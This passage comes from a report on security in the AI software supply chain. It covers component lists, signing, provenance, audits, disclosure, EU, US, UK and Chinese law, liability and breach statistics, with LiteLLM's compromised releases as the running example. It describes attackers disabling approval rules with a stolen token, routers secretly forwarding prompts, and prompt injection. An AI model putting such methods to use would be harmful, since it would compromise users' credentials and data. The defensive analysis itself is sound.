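A longer component list can be less accurate than a shorter one. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) compared four tools on 600 code repositories. For Python and Java, GitHub's tool listed more components than Microsoft's, but Microsoft's found more of the real ones and included fewer wrong ones. Researchers also haven't agreed on what to count. *Poking Around in the Dark* (2026) found no earlier work that defined a component, and some of the tests it reviewed covered only components installed through a package manager. A tool could do well on such a test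 and still miss code that a developer had copied into the project by hand.

### What a signature proves

To sign a file, a developer computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the file changes. The developer then combines the hash with a private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check that someone used the private key to sign this exact file. The check doesn't show whether the file is safe or whether the key's owner signed it.

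After the March attack, LiteLLM planned to sign its releases to protect users even if someone published a malicious version with stolen registry credentials. It also adopted Trusted Publishing, which PyPI had recommended. The build service proves its identity to PyPI and receives temporary permission to publish, so there is no permanent publishing token to steal.

*LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (박, 2026) reports that Trusted Publishing and signed Docker images were already in place when the October attack happened. They didn't stop it because, in LiteLLM's words, its pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. Checking the signature on the Docker image would have given a user more reason to trust the malicious version.

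The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) warns in its guidance on AI supply chains that signatures and hashes check data only against its source and don't reveal changes made before publication. Agencies from seven other countries co-signed the guidance.

LiteLLM replaced its signing key two days after the October attack. In November it switched to keyless signing, in which the build job gets a short-lived certificate instead of using a stored key. Attackers can no longer steal a stored signing key, but the change probably wouldn't have stopped the October attacker, whose build would also have received a certificate.

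Signing is less established for models than for packages. Batzolis and colleagues write that model signing has no widely adopted standards, so users cannot check the integrity of many models. A signature would let users detect whether someone had swapped a model file after its maker signed it. It would not make a pickle file safe to open, because opening a signed pickle still runs any code it contains.

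Choosing a file format that can't run code is better protection against unsafe files. The Australian guidance recommends such formats wherever possible and says they rarely have significant downsides. Yet *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reported that only 6.6% of the Hugging Face models released with weights used safetensors, one such format. That figure counts every model equally, however often it is downloaded, so the share of downloads in the safer format could be very different.

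### What a provenance record adds

A provenance record is a signed statement from the build system about how it made a file. It normally includes the file's hash and identifies the build job and source code used to make it. SLSA, a widely used framework, defines levels of assurance for such records. LiteLLM was adding SLSA records after March so that users could verify where a release came from.

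A record would have helped in October if it had named the lookalike repository "Berri-AI" as the source. A program that compared this name with "BerriAI" would have rejected the release, though a person might easily have missed the hyphen. If the record had named only LiteLLM's official release job, everything would have looked normal.

Comparing the release with the public source code was a more reliable way to find the malware. Singh reports that the security company SafeDep did this file by file. The source archive on PyPI closely matched a genuine LiteLLM commit, but five files differed. The differences in four of them were harmless and also appeared in legitimate releases. The fifth had one extra line, which made the build tool pack a folder named "cook" into the finished package. No public LiteLLM commit contained that line or that folder.

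An automatic check that required an exact match would also have flagged genuine LiteLLM releases, and users would soon have learned to ignore it. The release label was also unreliable, since the official label for version 1.107.0 pointed to code marked 1.108.0.

Reproducible builds would make the comparison clearer. If the same source always produces exactly the same file, a second machine can rebuild the release, and any difference suggests a mistake or an attack. Few companies manage this in practice, according to *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a day of discussions among ten practitioners from eight organisations. Many participants were unsure how to interpret the SLSA levels. They described having to check large volumes of provenance data and keep replacing keys. They considered it a central gap that companies often can't tell which process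 actually ran a build.

### What an outside audit examines

An outside auditor can ask about things that don't appear in a file, such as who may approve a release or whether the company revokes leaked keys. According to TechInformed, a SOC 2 audit can cover availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy as well as security.

Even an honest audit can miss a lot, because checking everything would take too long. Suppose the lamp shop's vendor made 400 changes to its application last year, four of them without the required review, and the auditor examines 25 changes at random. The chance of finding at least one of the four is

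1 − (375 × 374 × 373 × 372) / (400 × 399 × 398 × 397) ≈ 23%

If the auditor examined 100 changes, the chance would rise to 69%, but the work would be four times as much. Serious failures are often single events. LiteLLM failed to revoke one key in May, and it relaxed its approval rule only in the week of the October attack. An audit covering the months up to September could have found the unrevoked key but not the relaxed rule.

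A working control can also fail to protect the company if an attacker can turn it off. Wang reports that the October attacker first tried to get approval for the change that redirected the release system, but the repository's strict approval rules blocked the attempt. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch the rules off. An auditor who tested only the approval rules would have correctly passed them, but would not have found that the token could disable them.

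Some auditors examine code instead. After March, LiteLLM hired the security firm Veria Labs to audit its gateway, and LiteLLM fixed several serious flaws in version 1.83.0. But according to LiteLLM's list of affected versions, 1.83.0 still contained the key-check flaw that later let strangers read the gateway's database. LiteLLM learned of that flaw through its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who report security flaws. The audit was useful because it led to repairs, but a buyer couldn't have treated the audited version as safe.

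### The tools compared on four cases

The table shows the most that each tool could reasonably have done in four cases: the October LiteLLM release, a model file that runs code, a router that secretly forwards prompts to another company, and a stolen token such as those in the Salesloft Drift breach.

| Case | Bill of materials | Signature | Provenance record | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
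| October LiteLLM release | Helps trace affected machines | No help | Could detect it, if the record includes the source repository | Could prevent it by finding the unrevoked key |
| Unsafe model file | Could detect it, if the list includes the file format | Detects a file altered after signing | Helps trace how the file was made | Could prevent it by finding that the vendor loads unsafe formats |
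| Hidden router hop | No help | No help | No help | Could detect it with test prompts |
| Stolen access token | Helps trace which systems the token opens | No help | No help | Could prevent some thefts by finding badly stored tokens |

Audits look best here only because an auditor is free to examine anything. An auditor might not have asked about an experimental agent tool at LiteLLM, or happened to pick the right key. The cases also make signatures look less useful than they are, because signatures are designed to detect a different attack, in which someone replaces a genuine file on its way to the user.

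None of the documents would reveal the hidden hop, because the company that forwards the prompts also supplies the information about where they go. An auditor who read the router's policies and contracts might miss it too. Sending planted secrets, as Dragos did, tests where the prompts actually go.

A bill of materials would mainly have saved time in the case of the stolen token. A customer with a list of everything it had connected to Drift could have revoked its email tokens on the first day, without waiting for Google to confirm that the attackers had used those too.

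### Whether anyone reads the lists

Critics of bills of materials can argue that buyers don't read them and attackers will. The experience of practitioners in Rahman and colleagues' report supports the first claim. They already receive more alerts about vulnerable packages than they can handle, and their scanners give conflicting results. Most teams let developers choose components freely and respond when a tool later flags a problem. A lamp shop with no technical staff would not act on a list of 200 packages.

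Batzolis and colleagues warn that an overly detailed component list can reveal information that enables targeted attacks. They add that someone could forge a list, and a buyer who relied on a forged list would be worse off than one who had no list.

Nobody needs to read a component list on an ordinary day. A program can search it when news of a malicious version breaks, and the vendor can run that search for all 300 shops. Keeping the list secret also protects less than it seems to, because anyone can find exposed gateways without it by scanning the internet, as Wiz did. If a component can't be seen from outside, the vendor can give the list to its customers without publishing it on its website.

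A vendor can use component lists to check whether it ever installed a malicious version only if the lists are current. Suppose one of its machines installed the malicious LiteLLM 1.107.0 and replaced it a week later. A vendor that makes a new list once a month would have about a 23% chance of making one in that week. Otherwise, its lists would omit the malicious version, and the vendor could wrongly conclude that it had never used that version. The vendor needs to make a new list for every build and keep the old ones.

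The Australian guidance advises keeping a register of model versions that the organisation has verified, tested and approved, as well as using bills of materials. Such a register suits a small deployer better than a full component list because someone else can do the checking. Participants at the S3C2 summit similarly suggested that large platforms such as Google or GitHub publish sets of packages they have audited.

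The practitioners also described measures that protect a company without revealing anything new about its components. One is to cut a build machine's outgoing network connection once it has downloaded its packages, so that malware running during the build cannot send out the keys it finds. Some organisations block MCP connectors by default, because agents can use them to bring in code and documents in ways that are hard to see.

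### How flaws become public

Ideally, someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the developer, who fixes it and then publishes a warning. The flaw gets a number in the CVE catalogue, and scanners can then check a bill of materials against the catalogue. If this process fails, the scanner has nothing to match, and the bill of materials is of little use for finding known flaws.

Many security problems in AI projects never receive a CVE entry. *What Can We Learn From Developer-Reported Security Issues and Solutions of AI Projects?* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) examines 2.2 million discussions from Hugging Face and linked GitHub projects. A classifier trained to find security discussions identified 312,868, or 14%. A search for obvious words such as "vulnerability" would have found only about 1%. The number of security discussions grew much faster than the number of CVE entries.

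The total is approximate because the researchers checked the classifier on only 100 posts, and many discussions may concern the same problem or turn out to be harmless. But a company that follows only the official catalogue is probably missing many problems. The paper also cites earlier research that found flaws took up to 392 days to appear in a public vulnerability database.

Informal reports can be much quicker. When attackers published malicious versions of Ultralytics, a popular package for image recognition, developers noticed that the package on PyPI didn't match its source and reported it on GitHub. Users of other projects that depended on Ultralytics found cryptominers on their machines and reported them separately. People used the main discussion, which drew more than 150 posts and reactions, to work out what had happened and how to respond.

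Nguyen and colleagues also read 753 of the posts closely and sorted them into 32 kinds of problem and 24 kinds of solution. Solutions to problems with models and data were scarce and often indirect. A developer can correct a faulty line of code and issue a new version, but a model that reveals private data or produces harmful output may have no such fix. The CVE system suits faulty code far better than it suits problems with models. It also has no obvious way to record a router that quietly passes prompts to a reseller, since no software version is at fault.

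Vulnerability reports also fail when the developer doesn't respond. LiteLLM, for example, didn't answer Obsidian Security's messages for six weeks. A bug bounty gives outsiders a reason to keep trying, but its terms influence what they look for. LiteLLM offers to pay for reports of attacks on its supply chain and of ways to access the gateway without a login. Neither category clearly covers the flaw Obsidian found, which lets an ordinary user become an administrator.

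Attackers can learn from a public fix, so after the October attack LiteLLM decided to release fixes for its most severe flaws through a private registry first and to publish the fixes and warnings later. It said it would do the same for the worst problems found in a code review by the security firm Trail of Bits, which worked with OpenAI on the programme.

Releasing a fix to a private registry before the public release helps the enterprise customers who have access to it. Everyone else unknowingly keeps running the vulnerable version during the delay. An attacker who obtained the private fix could compare it with the public version and learn about the flaw before most users did. A shorter delay reduces this risk but gives enterprise customers less time to install the fix before the public release.

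A deployer several steps down the chain may miss a warning because it doesn't know which component the warning concerns. The Australian guidance therefore advises organisations to make sure their suppliers, and their suppliers' suppliers, report vulnerabilities and incidents as soon as they discover them, and to put security requirements in the contract. A large bank can insist on such a clause, but the lamp shop, which pays $100 a month, will probably have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

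## What the law requires of AI suppliers and what it leaves out

A law can give the lamp shop protections it is too small to negotiate for itself. The European Union has the most detailed rules on software security, but many of them don't apply yet.

| EU law | What it regulates | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting of exploited flaws and severe incidents | 11 September 2026 |
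| Product Liability Directive | Compensation for defective products, including software | 9 December 2026 |
| AI Act | Systems with a high-risk use, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Security of products | 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act | High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/2847*) covers commercial software and hardware that can connect to a device or network. From December 2027, a manufacturer must assess a product's security risks, ship it with secure default settings and fix its flaws for at least five years, or for its expected lifetime if that is shorter. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

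The rule on default settings would address one of the simplest problems with AI gateways, which is that some owners never replace the default master key. A manufacturer that sold a gateway with such a key in 2028 would have trouble arguing that its default settings were secure.

The Act also bans selling products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. It is unclear how this applies to prompt injection, which is well known and has no general patch. A literal reading could keep any assistant that reads product reviews off the market. Regulators will more likely accept a product if the manufacturer has limited what an attacker can do, because the requirements depend on the manufacturer's risk assessment.

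Manufacturers must keep a machine-readable list of components, but it only has to cover top-level dependencies, the ones the developers chose themselves. They don't have to show the list to customers. If the lamp shop's vendor chose 20 packages and 180 more came with them, it would only have to list the 20, but it would still be responsible for fixing flaws in all 200.

A manufacturer must exercise due diligence before using someone else's component. The Act suggests checking whether the component gets regular security updates and whether public databases list any flaws in it. Both are sensible checks, but the malicious LiteLLM release of October would have passed them on the morning it appeared.

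The reporting duties already apply. A manufacturer that learns of an exploited flaw or a severe incident must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. Both go to a national cybersecurity response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must send a final report within 14 days of a fix for a flaw, or within a month of the fuller notice for an incident. It must also tell affected users.

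The Act also covers immature products. A company can release unfinished software that doesn't meet the requirements, but only for a limited testing period and with a visible warning, so it can't sell a product for years and excuse its flaws by calling it a beta version.

### Hosted services and open-source software

Many AI products run mostly on the supplier's computers. The Cyber Resilience Act covers this remote processing only if the manufacturer is responsible for its design and the product needs it to perform one of its functions. If the lamp shop installs the vendor's plugin on its web server, the plugin is a product, and the Act also covers the vendor's own servers behind it. The router and the inference provider are other companies' cloud services, so the Act does not cover them. If the shop installs nothing and only uses the vendor's website, the vendor's service may fall outside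 the Act.

Another EU law, the NIS2 directive, requires cloud companies to manage security risks, including those from suppliers, and to report significant incidents. It generally applies only to companies with at least 50 staff or more than €10 million in turnover. The lamp shop's vendor, with a turnover of $360,000, is far too small to be covered.

EU data protection law, the GDPR, has no such size limit. It makes the shop responsible for its customers' data, which the vendor processes on the shop's behalf. The vendor needs written authorisation before it brings in another company to process the data. If a router secretly forwarded the brother's address to a reseller, that would therefore probably already be illegal. Such forwarding is hard to detect, however, and Dragos needed planted secrets to discover it.

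Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the duties attached to open-source software depend on whether anyone makes money from it. Volunteers who contribute code have no duties, and neither does a public registry merely for hosting packages. A company that uses free software to sell a paid edition or other services is a manufacturer and has the full set of duties.

A third group, which the Act calls stewards, falls between these two. It includes foundations that support projects used in commercial products. Stewards must have a security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report some incidents. The European Union exempted them from fines, so compliance relies heavily on their goodwill.

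### The AI Act

The AI Act sets its strictest security rules for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications. Article 15 requires these systems to resist outsiders' attempts to change how they behave. Where appropriate, the provider must protect against tampering with training data or pre-trained models, and against inputs designed to make the model fail. These requirements come closer than the Cyber Resilience Act to naming the weaknesses that AI adds to ordinary software.

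Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company that sells a high-risk system must have a written agreement with the suppliers of its models, tools and components (the law firm Osborne Clarke sets out the current text in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The agreement must specify the information and technical access the seller needs to comply with the Act. Publicly available open-source tools other than general-purpose models are exempt, so the packages inside an application may come with no agreement.

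Article 25 also covers a customer who turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one. The original supplier must then provide technical documents, disclose known weaknesses and give access for testing. But it can avoid this duty by adding one sentence to its terms that clearly forbids customers from turning its system into a high-risk one.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, allows authorities to fine companies that break these two supply-chain rules. It also postpones both rules, along with the other duties for high-risk systems. For systems with a high-risk use, the duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 and will now start 16 months later. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates the change to 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

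Article 53 already requires makers of general-purpose models to give technical documentation to companies that build AI systems on those models, with some exceptions for open-source models. This helps a vendor choose a model, but the vendor's customers have no such right. A programmer who uses Cursor's editor couldn't demand the name of the base model under this rule, because the programmer isn't building an AI system on it.

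Article 55 adds security duties for the most powerful models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk. Their makers must test them against attacks, report serious incidents and protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. These duties make it harder to steal a model's weights, but they don't cover the gateways, packages and connectors that other companies add.

The AI Act requires very little security of the lamp shop's assistant because it is neither a high-risk system nor a general-purpose model. Its vendor mainly has to make sure shoppers know they are talking to a machine. The Act classifies systems by their purpose, and answering questions about parcels is harmless. But the assistant's purpose has little to do with the danger that a thief could break into the vendor and get the tokens for 300 order databases.

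### Compensation for defective software

The new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not careless (strict liability). It replaces a 1985 directive and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Each EU country applies it through its own national law.

The new directive treats software as a product, whether the buyer installs it or uses it over the internet, so it covers hosted services that the Cyber Resilience Act leaves out. Both the maker of a faulty component and the company that built it into a product can be liable. Free open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially.

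A lack of security updates can make a product defective. The manufacturer can't avoid paying just because a hacker exploited the flaw, and it can't exclude its liability in a contract. Courts can order it to disclose evidence, which matters when only the manufacturer knows how the product works.

Only individuals can claim, not companies, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Property used only for work and data used for professional purposes don't count. If malware in a program erased the lamp customer's family photos, she could claim the cost of restoring them. If a thief copied her brother's address, he would have no claim under the directive, because the original data would still be intact.

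The directive also leaves out privacy violations and purely financial losses. The thefts from LiteLLM's users, Drift's customers and the inference providers mostly involved copied records and stolen keys, so most of the victims would have received no compensation under the directive even if it had applied at the time.

### Procurement and enforcement in the United States

The United States has no general federal law on the security of commercial software. The federal government has used its buying power instead. From 2022, its agencies had to collect signed statements from software suppliers confirming that they followed secure development practices. In January 2026, the White House budget office withdrew that requirement and left each agency to decide what to ask for, based on its own risks. An agency can still demand a signed statement or a list of the software's components.

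Congress ordered the Defense Department in December 2025 to write a security framework for the AI it buys. A supplier that makes false statements about security to win federal work can also be sued for up to three times the government's loss. In 2025, the biotechnology company Illumina paid $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had sold agencies genetic sequencing systems with software vulnerabilities. None of this protects the lamp shop, whose vendor may never sell to the government.

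State AI laws concentrate on the largest developers. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires these developers to publish how they secure unreleased model weights and to report certain critical safety incidents to the state. New York passed a similar law, due to take effect in January 2027. Neither law is aimed at young companies that sell chat assistants.

Consumer-protection law applies more widely, because it covers what almost any company tells its customers. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, including false claims about security. In 2025 it ordered the web-hosting company GoDaddy to set up a proper security programme after accusing it of misleading customers.

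States have similar powers and have begun to use them against AI companies. *Oregon and Virginia sue SpaceX over what Grok's makers said about safety* (Robinson, 2026) describes two lawsuits from November over sexualised images that the Grok chatbot produced. Virginia alleges that the companies misrepresented their safeguards and concealed facts about Grok. Oregon makes similar allegations and also calls several design choices unconscionable, including the failure to build safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

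These lawsuits are about harmful images, but the same argument could apply to security. DeepDelver's employer reportedly won deals using a web page that listed security measures the company didn't have. A state could treat such a page as a false claim about a product. The maximum penalty is $25,000 per wilful violation in Oregon and $2,500 in Virginia, so the total penalty would depend largely on how many violations a court counts. The argument is harder to use against a company that promises nothing about security, which may encourage vendors to keep their claims vague.

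### Britain and China

Britain has relied mainly on guidance for software suppliers. It bans default passwords on connected consumer devices such as cameras, but its codes of practice for software and AI security are voluntary. The government introduced a bill in November 2025 to extend existing cyber-security duties to managed service providers and critical suppliers. According to RUSI's commentary, defence and some critical infrastructure already have minimum security requirements, but these only partly cover hosted services and third-party models.

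Since 2021, China has required suppliers to report any flaw they learn of in their products to the industry ministry within two days, even if nobody has exploited it. The EU requires suppliers to report a flaw only if attackers are already using it. The Chinese rule gives the authorities earlier warning, but it also gives the state a collection of unpatched flaws that its own hackers could use.

### Why contracts rarely cover the whole loss

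Most software contracts limit what the supplier has to pay if something goes wrong, often to the amount the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Many also exclude indirect losses, such as lost sales. Large customers may negotiate a higher limit for data breaches.

The lamp shop pays its vendor $1,200 a year, so that would be the most it could recover. If a breach caused $20 million in harm and all 300 shops recovered the maximum, the vendor would pay $360,000, or 1.8% of the harm. In the earlier example of testing time, a vendor that bore 15% or less of the harm did no testing.

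The vendor's own suppliers also limit their liability. The vendor pays $216,000 a year for models and hosting, so it could recover at most that amount, even if all the money went to one supplier and that supplier caused the breach. Each company's liability depends on the price of its service, even though the harm from a breach depends on the data the company handles.

A reasonable argument for these limits is that few shops would buy the assistant if its price covered the risk of a breach. In the earlier example, the vendor's risk of a breach amounted to $2 million of harm on average. If it faced that risk every year, covering it would cost each shop about $6,700 a year, more than five times what it pays now. But leaving the cost out of the price doesn't remove it, and part of it falls on people like the customer's brother.

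Many courts won't enforce a liability limit if the supplier caused the harm deliberately or through gross negligence, and some countries restrict unfair standard terms. But the shop would have to prove its case, which could easily cost more than the $1,200 at stake.

Gözüküçük-Ugurlu warns that companies that focus on contracts and overlook deeper risks get a false sense of control. A clause that promises compensation can reassure a company's lawyers even when nobody has checked the supplier's systems. The clause is also worth little if the supplier can't pay, as may happen with a young AI vendor after a large breach.

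### Claims by people without a contract

The customer's brother has no contract with any company that handled his address, so a liability limit doesn't bind him, but he can't sue for breach of contract either. He would normally have to show negligence, meaning that a company owed him a duty of care, failed to meet it and caused his loss.

Courts in many countries are reluctant to award compensation for negligence when the loss is purely financial. In the English case *Spartan Steel* (1973), workmen damaged a power cable and cut off a factory's electricity. The factory recovered compensation for the metal spoiled in its furnace and the lost profit on that batch, but not for the four further batches it could have made if the power had stayed on.

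The rule exists because financial losses can spread so widely that, without a limit on liability, one careless mistake could bankrupt almost anyone. One damaged cable can cost hundreds of businesses a day's sales, and a compromised package could do the same to many thousands. But the rule fits data theft badly, because stealing an address or key rarely damages anything physical.

American courts disagree about how to apply it to data breaches. In 2018, Pennsylvania's highest court let employees sue the hospital operator UPMC over their stolen personal data because it had required them to provide that data. The brother's position is weaker, since he gave nothing to the vendor or its suppliers. Under a 2021 Supreme Court ruling, people who sue in federal court also need more than a risk of future harm to get damages.

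Even when a court accepts such a claim, it can be hard to prove where the stolen data came from. Suppose a fraudster uses the brother's address, and five companies that held it have had breaches. If each is equally likely to be the source, the chance that any particular one caused his loss is only 20%, and courts usually require more than 50%.

The brother would do better under the GDPR, if it applies to the shop. He could claim from the shop or the vendor for distress as well as financial loss, and a company responsible for processing the data would have to prove that it was not to blame. The EU's highest court has held that a well-founded fear of misuse can be enough for a claim. But he could not use the GDPR against a company that only wrote a package and never handled his data. The European Commission proposed rules to make it easier to prove fault when AI causes harm, but withdrew them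 in 2025.

### The law applied to the October LiteLLM release

The malicious LiteLLM release came out on 21 October 2026, less than six weeks after the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties began. It fits the definition of a severe incident because it put malicious code into a product and ran that code on users' machines. The Act applies to American companies that supply software commercially in the EU.

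LiteLLM's core software is free, but its maker also sells to enterprise customers, so the maker is probably a manufacturer under the Act. If it were a steward, the authorities could not fine it, but it would still have to report, because the attacker used the systems on which LiteLLM is developed.

Wang writes that LiteLLM became aware of the release shortly before 13:00 UTC. Its early warning was due by about the same time on 22 October, its fuller notice by 24 October, and its final report by 24 November at the latest. The reports go to ENISA and one national response team. If a company has no office, representative, importer or distributor in the EU, the national team is the one in the country where it has the most users. LiteLLM might not know which country that is, since anyone can download its package without registering.

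LiteLLM also posted regular updates during its investigation, and Wang admits that some of the assumptions in them turned out to be wrong. The risk of such errors is a fair objection to very short deadlines. The Act partly addresses it by requiring little information in the first 24 hours and more detail later. It also exempts small companies from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline, though not the 72-hour one.

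In May, before the reporting duty applied, LiteLLM leaked its master key, which made the attack possible. A similar leak today might count as a severe incident, because the key could let someone put malicious code into the product. If LiteLLM had been required to tell an authority how it responded to the leak, someone there might have noticed that the key still worked.

PyPI had no duties under the Act for hosting the package. A company that installed the release and lost personal data would normally have had to report the loss to a data protection authority, and also to the people affected if the risk to them was high. If the lamp shop's vendor had lost data this way, it would have had to tell the shop, which would then have made the report.

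Martin reports that LiteLLM told anyone who had installed the release on an internet-connected computer to assume their credentials had been stolen. The table shows who could try to recover their losses.

| Who lost something | Possible claim | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM's paying customer | Breach of contract with LiteLLM | Any limit on liability |
| Company using the free version | Negligence by LiteLLM | The open-source licence, and a purely financial loss |
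| Person whose data one of these companies lost | GDPR claim against that company | Proving that the theft caused the harm |
| Individual developer with a stolen key | Product liability claim against LiteLLM | The release came out too early, and theft is not covered |

The second row probably covers the largest group. A company that installed LiteLLM as a dependency of another package might face a large bill for someone else's use of AI models. It would have no contract with LiteLLM and no physical damage to claim for. Its cloud supplier might waive the bill, but usually wouldn't have to.

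The March attack may provide a better test of outsiders' rights, because some of the people whose data Mercor lost are suing LiteLLM's maker in Texas. Australian police have charged two men who allegedly belonged to TeamPCP, the group behind the attack. A conviction might deter other attackers, but victims rarely recover their costs that way.

### Whether suppliers should have stricter duties

The economic case for stricter duties is that a supplier will test more if it has to pay for harm that currently falls on others. There is some evidence that suppliers respond to legal pressure. In *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities*, Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues (2012) combined records from a national database of flaws, an American government response team and vendors' websites. They used survival analysis, which estimates how long something takes to happen,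 to find what affects how quickly vendors release patches.

Vendors patched faster under legislative pressure. They also patched flaws that threatened the confidentiality or integrity of data faster than those that threatened a system's availability. Temizkan and colleagues conclude that suitable regulation can push vendors towards security decisions that are better for society.

This supports the reporting and patching duties in the Cyber Resilience Act more than it supports new rules on AI. The study predates today's AI products, and it measured how quickly vendors released patches, not how many flaws their products had or how much harm followed. Faster patches also help less when customers don't install them. But many young AI companies have been slow to respond to warnings about leaked keys and reports of flaws, and legal pressure could plausibly make them respond faster.

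Opponents argue that small suppliers would bear too much of the cost. Suppose that complying with a security law costs the lamp shop's vendor $60,000 a year. With 300 customers, the vendor would need about $17 more a month from each shop, which many might accept on top of the $100 they already pay. A newer rival with only 30 shops would need $167 more a month from each, which exceeds its current price. The law could therefore protect the established vendor from competition while improving its security.

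The European Union accepted part of this argument when it postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. It found that delays in technical standards and in national authorities' preparations had made compliance more expensive than expected. That is a good reason to give companies clear standards before enforcing a rule, but a weaker reason to have no rule, especially for cheap measures such as replacing a default key or revoking a leaked one.

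Delays also give companies a reason to release products before the new duties start. High-risk AI systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Cyber Resilience Act has a similar exemption for products sold before 11 December 2027. A company could therefore save money by launching just before the deadline. The saving may not last, because AI products change often and a substantial change ends the exemption.

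The objection about open-source maintainers is strongest when they are unpaid. A volunteer who had to meet a 72-hour deadline might stop publishing, leaving every product that used the package dependent on unmaintained code. The Cyber Resilience Act largely avoids this by placing the duties on companies that make money from the software. A company that finds a flaw in an open-source component must report it to the maintainer and share any fix it has written. Maintainers may still get more questionnaires from companies doing due diligence, but they don't have to answer them.

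RUSI's commentary suggests voluntary standards for low-risk uses and binding rules for defence and critical infrastructure. This would spare many small companies, but, like the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, it doesn't account for a supplier's access to other organisations' systems. A shop's chat assistant would count as low risk even if its vendor held credentials for several hundred customer databases. A threshold based on how many organisations' credentials a supplier holds would cover that vendor but not a company of the same size that holds none.

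## How much harm has been measured and how much of it is due to AI

Stricter rules for suppliers that hold many organisations' credentials are worthwhile only if breaches at suppliers do a lot of harm. No public source totals the harm from insecure AI products. The closest figures come from two annual reports on data breaches of all kinds and from studies of flaws in AI software.

### What the large breach reports count

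Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries. Almost a hundred organisations supplied the cases, including forensics firms, law enforcement, insurance brokers and reinsurers. Verizon counts an event as a breach only if someone confirmed that data reached an unauthorised party, so an exposed gateway alone would not count.

Suppliers played a part in 48% of the breaches, up from 30% a year earlier. The 30% was double the previous year's 15%, according to Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025). Verizon calls these suppliers "third parties", so the figure doesn't include outsiders like the lamp customer's brother.

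SOCRadar's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) lists the three kinds of breach behind the 48%. Attackers exploited a flaw in a supplier's software, broke into a supplier that held the victim's data, or used a supplier's connection to the victim's systems. The first kind is so broad that a company that never patched its firewall counts the same as one that lost records through Drift. The share of breaches that began with a software flaw also rose from 20% to 31%, which probably explains part of the increase in supplier breaches.

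Verizon's key findings don't include a figure for breaches of AI systems. The main source for that figure is a yearly study that the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducts for IBM. The 2026 edition covers 602 organisations that had a breach between March 2025 and February 2026, and reports that more than 20% of them had a breach that targeted an AI model or application (IBM, 2026). The previous edition, *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, put the share at 13% (IBM, 2025).

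IBM also publishes a figure for attackers who used AI, and Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports one from the same study for "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that employees use without approval. These figures measure different things but are easy to confuse.

| Source | What it measures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Verizon | Breaches in which a supplier played a part | 48% |
| IBM | Breached organisations that reported an attack on their AI | Over 20% |
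| IBM | Malicious breaches in which the attacker used AI | 25% |
| Cybersecurity Dive, on IBM's study | Security incidents involving unapproved AI tools | 43% |

Using a cloned voice to trick a bank clerk counts in the third row, even if the bank has no AI. Only the second row covers insecure AI products, and it depends on how each organisation describes its own breach. A Drift customer could reasonably have reported its breach as an attack on an AI application, a stolen token or a supplier's failure.

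Both datasets also end too early to include most of the 2026 attacks on AI suppliers. Verizon's cases end in November 2025 and IBM's in February 2026, before the LiteLLM compromises, the October thefts from hosting companies and the breaches that Dragos detected with planted secrets.

### Why the totals are unreliable

IBM studied only organisations that had already had a breach, so its 20% figure does not show how likely an AI breach is. If 5% of all organisations have a breach in a year, about 1% have one that targets their AI, and if half of all organisations have a breach, 10% have one that targets their AI.

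The rise from 13% to more than 20% doesn't show that AI products became less secure either. Verizon found that the share of employees who regularly use AI on work devices tripled in a year, from 15% to 45%. The two reports cover different organisations, so dividing one figure by the other wouldn't give a reliable measure of risk per user. But if AI use grew faster than AI breaches, the risk per user may have fallen.

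Disclosure rules also affect the numbers. In Verizon's data, 96% of security incidents in healthcare were confirmed breaches, compared with 34% in finance. Many countries require hospitals to report lost patient records, so their breaches are more likely to enter the data than attacks stopped before they reach any records. The gap therefore probably overstates any difference in how well the two industries stop attacks. Verizon warns that reporting requirements can produce differences between industries.

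Insurance claims would be better evidence of cost, because an insurer checks a loss before paying. But they leave out uninsured firms and losses too small to claim for, and a policy pays the company that bought it, not other people who were harmed. Public databases of AI incidents depend heavily on news reports, so they over-represent events that journalists find interesting. All these sources miss thefts that nobody noticed, which is a particular problem with prompts, as the Dragos study showed.

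Other biases push the numbers up. IBM and Verizon both sell security services, and frightening figures help sell them. The number of breaches also depends on whether researchers count break-ins or victims. The Drift theft was a single break-in, but its roughly 700 potential victims, counted separately, would make up about 3% of a dataset the size of Verizon's.

### Flaws in AI software

Counts of flaws are more clearly defined than counts of breaches, but they don't measure harm. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) collected 295 security advisories (public warnings about flaws in packages) that GitHub published between January 2025 and January 2026 and that mentioned language models or related tools. About a fifth of the flaws had no fix when they collected the data.

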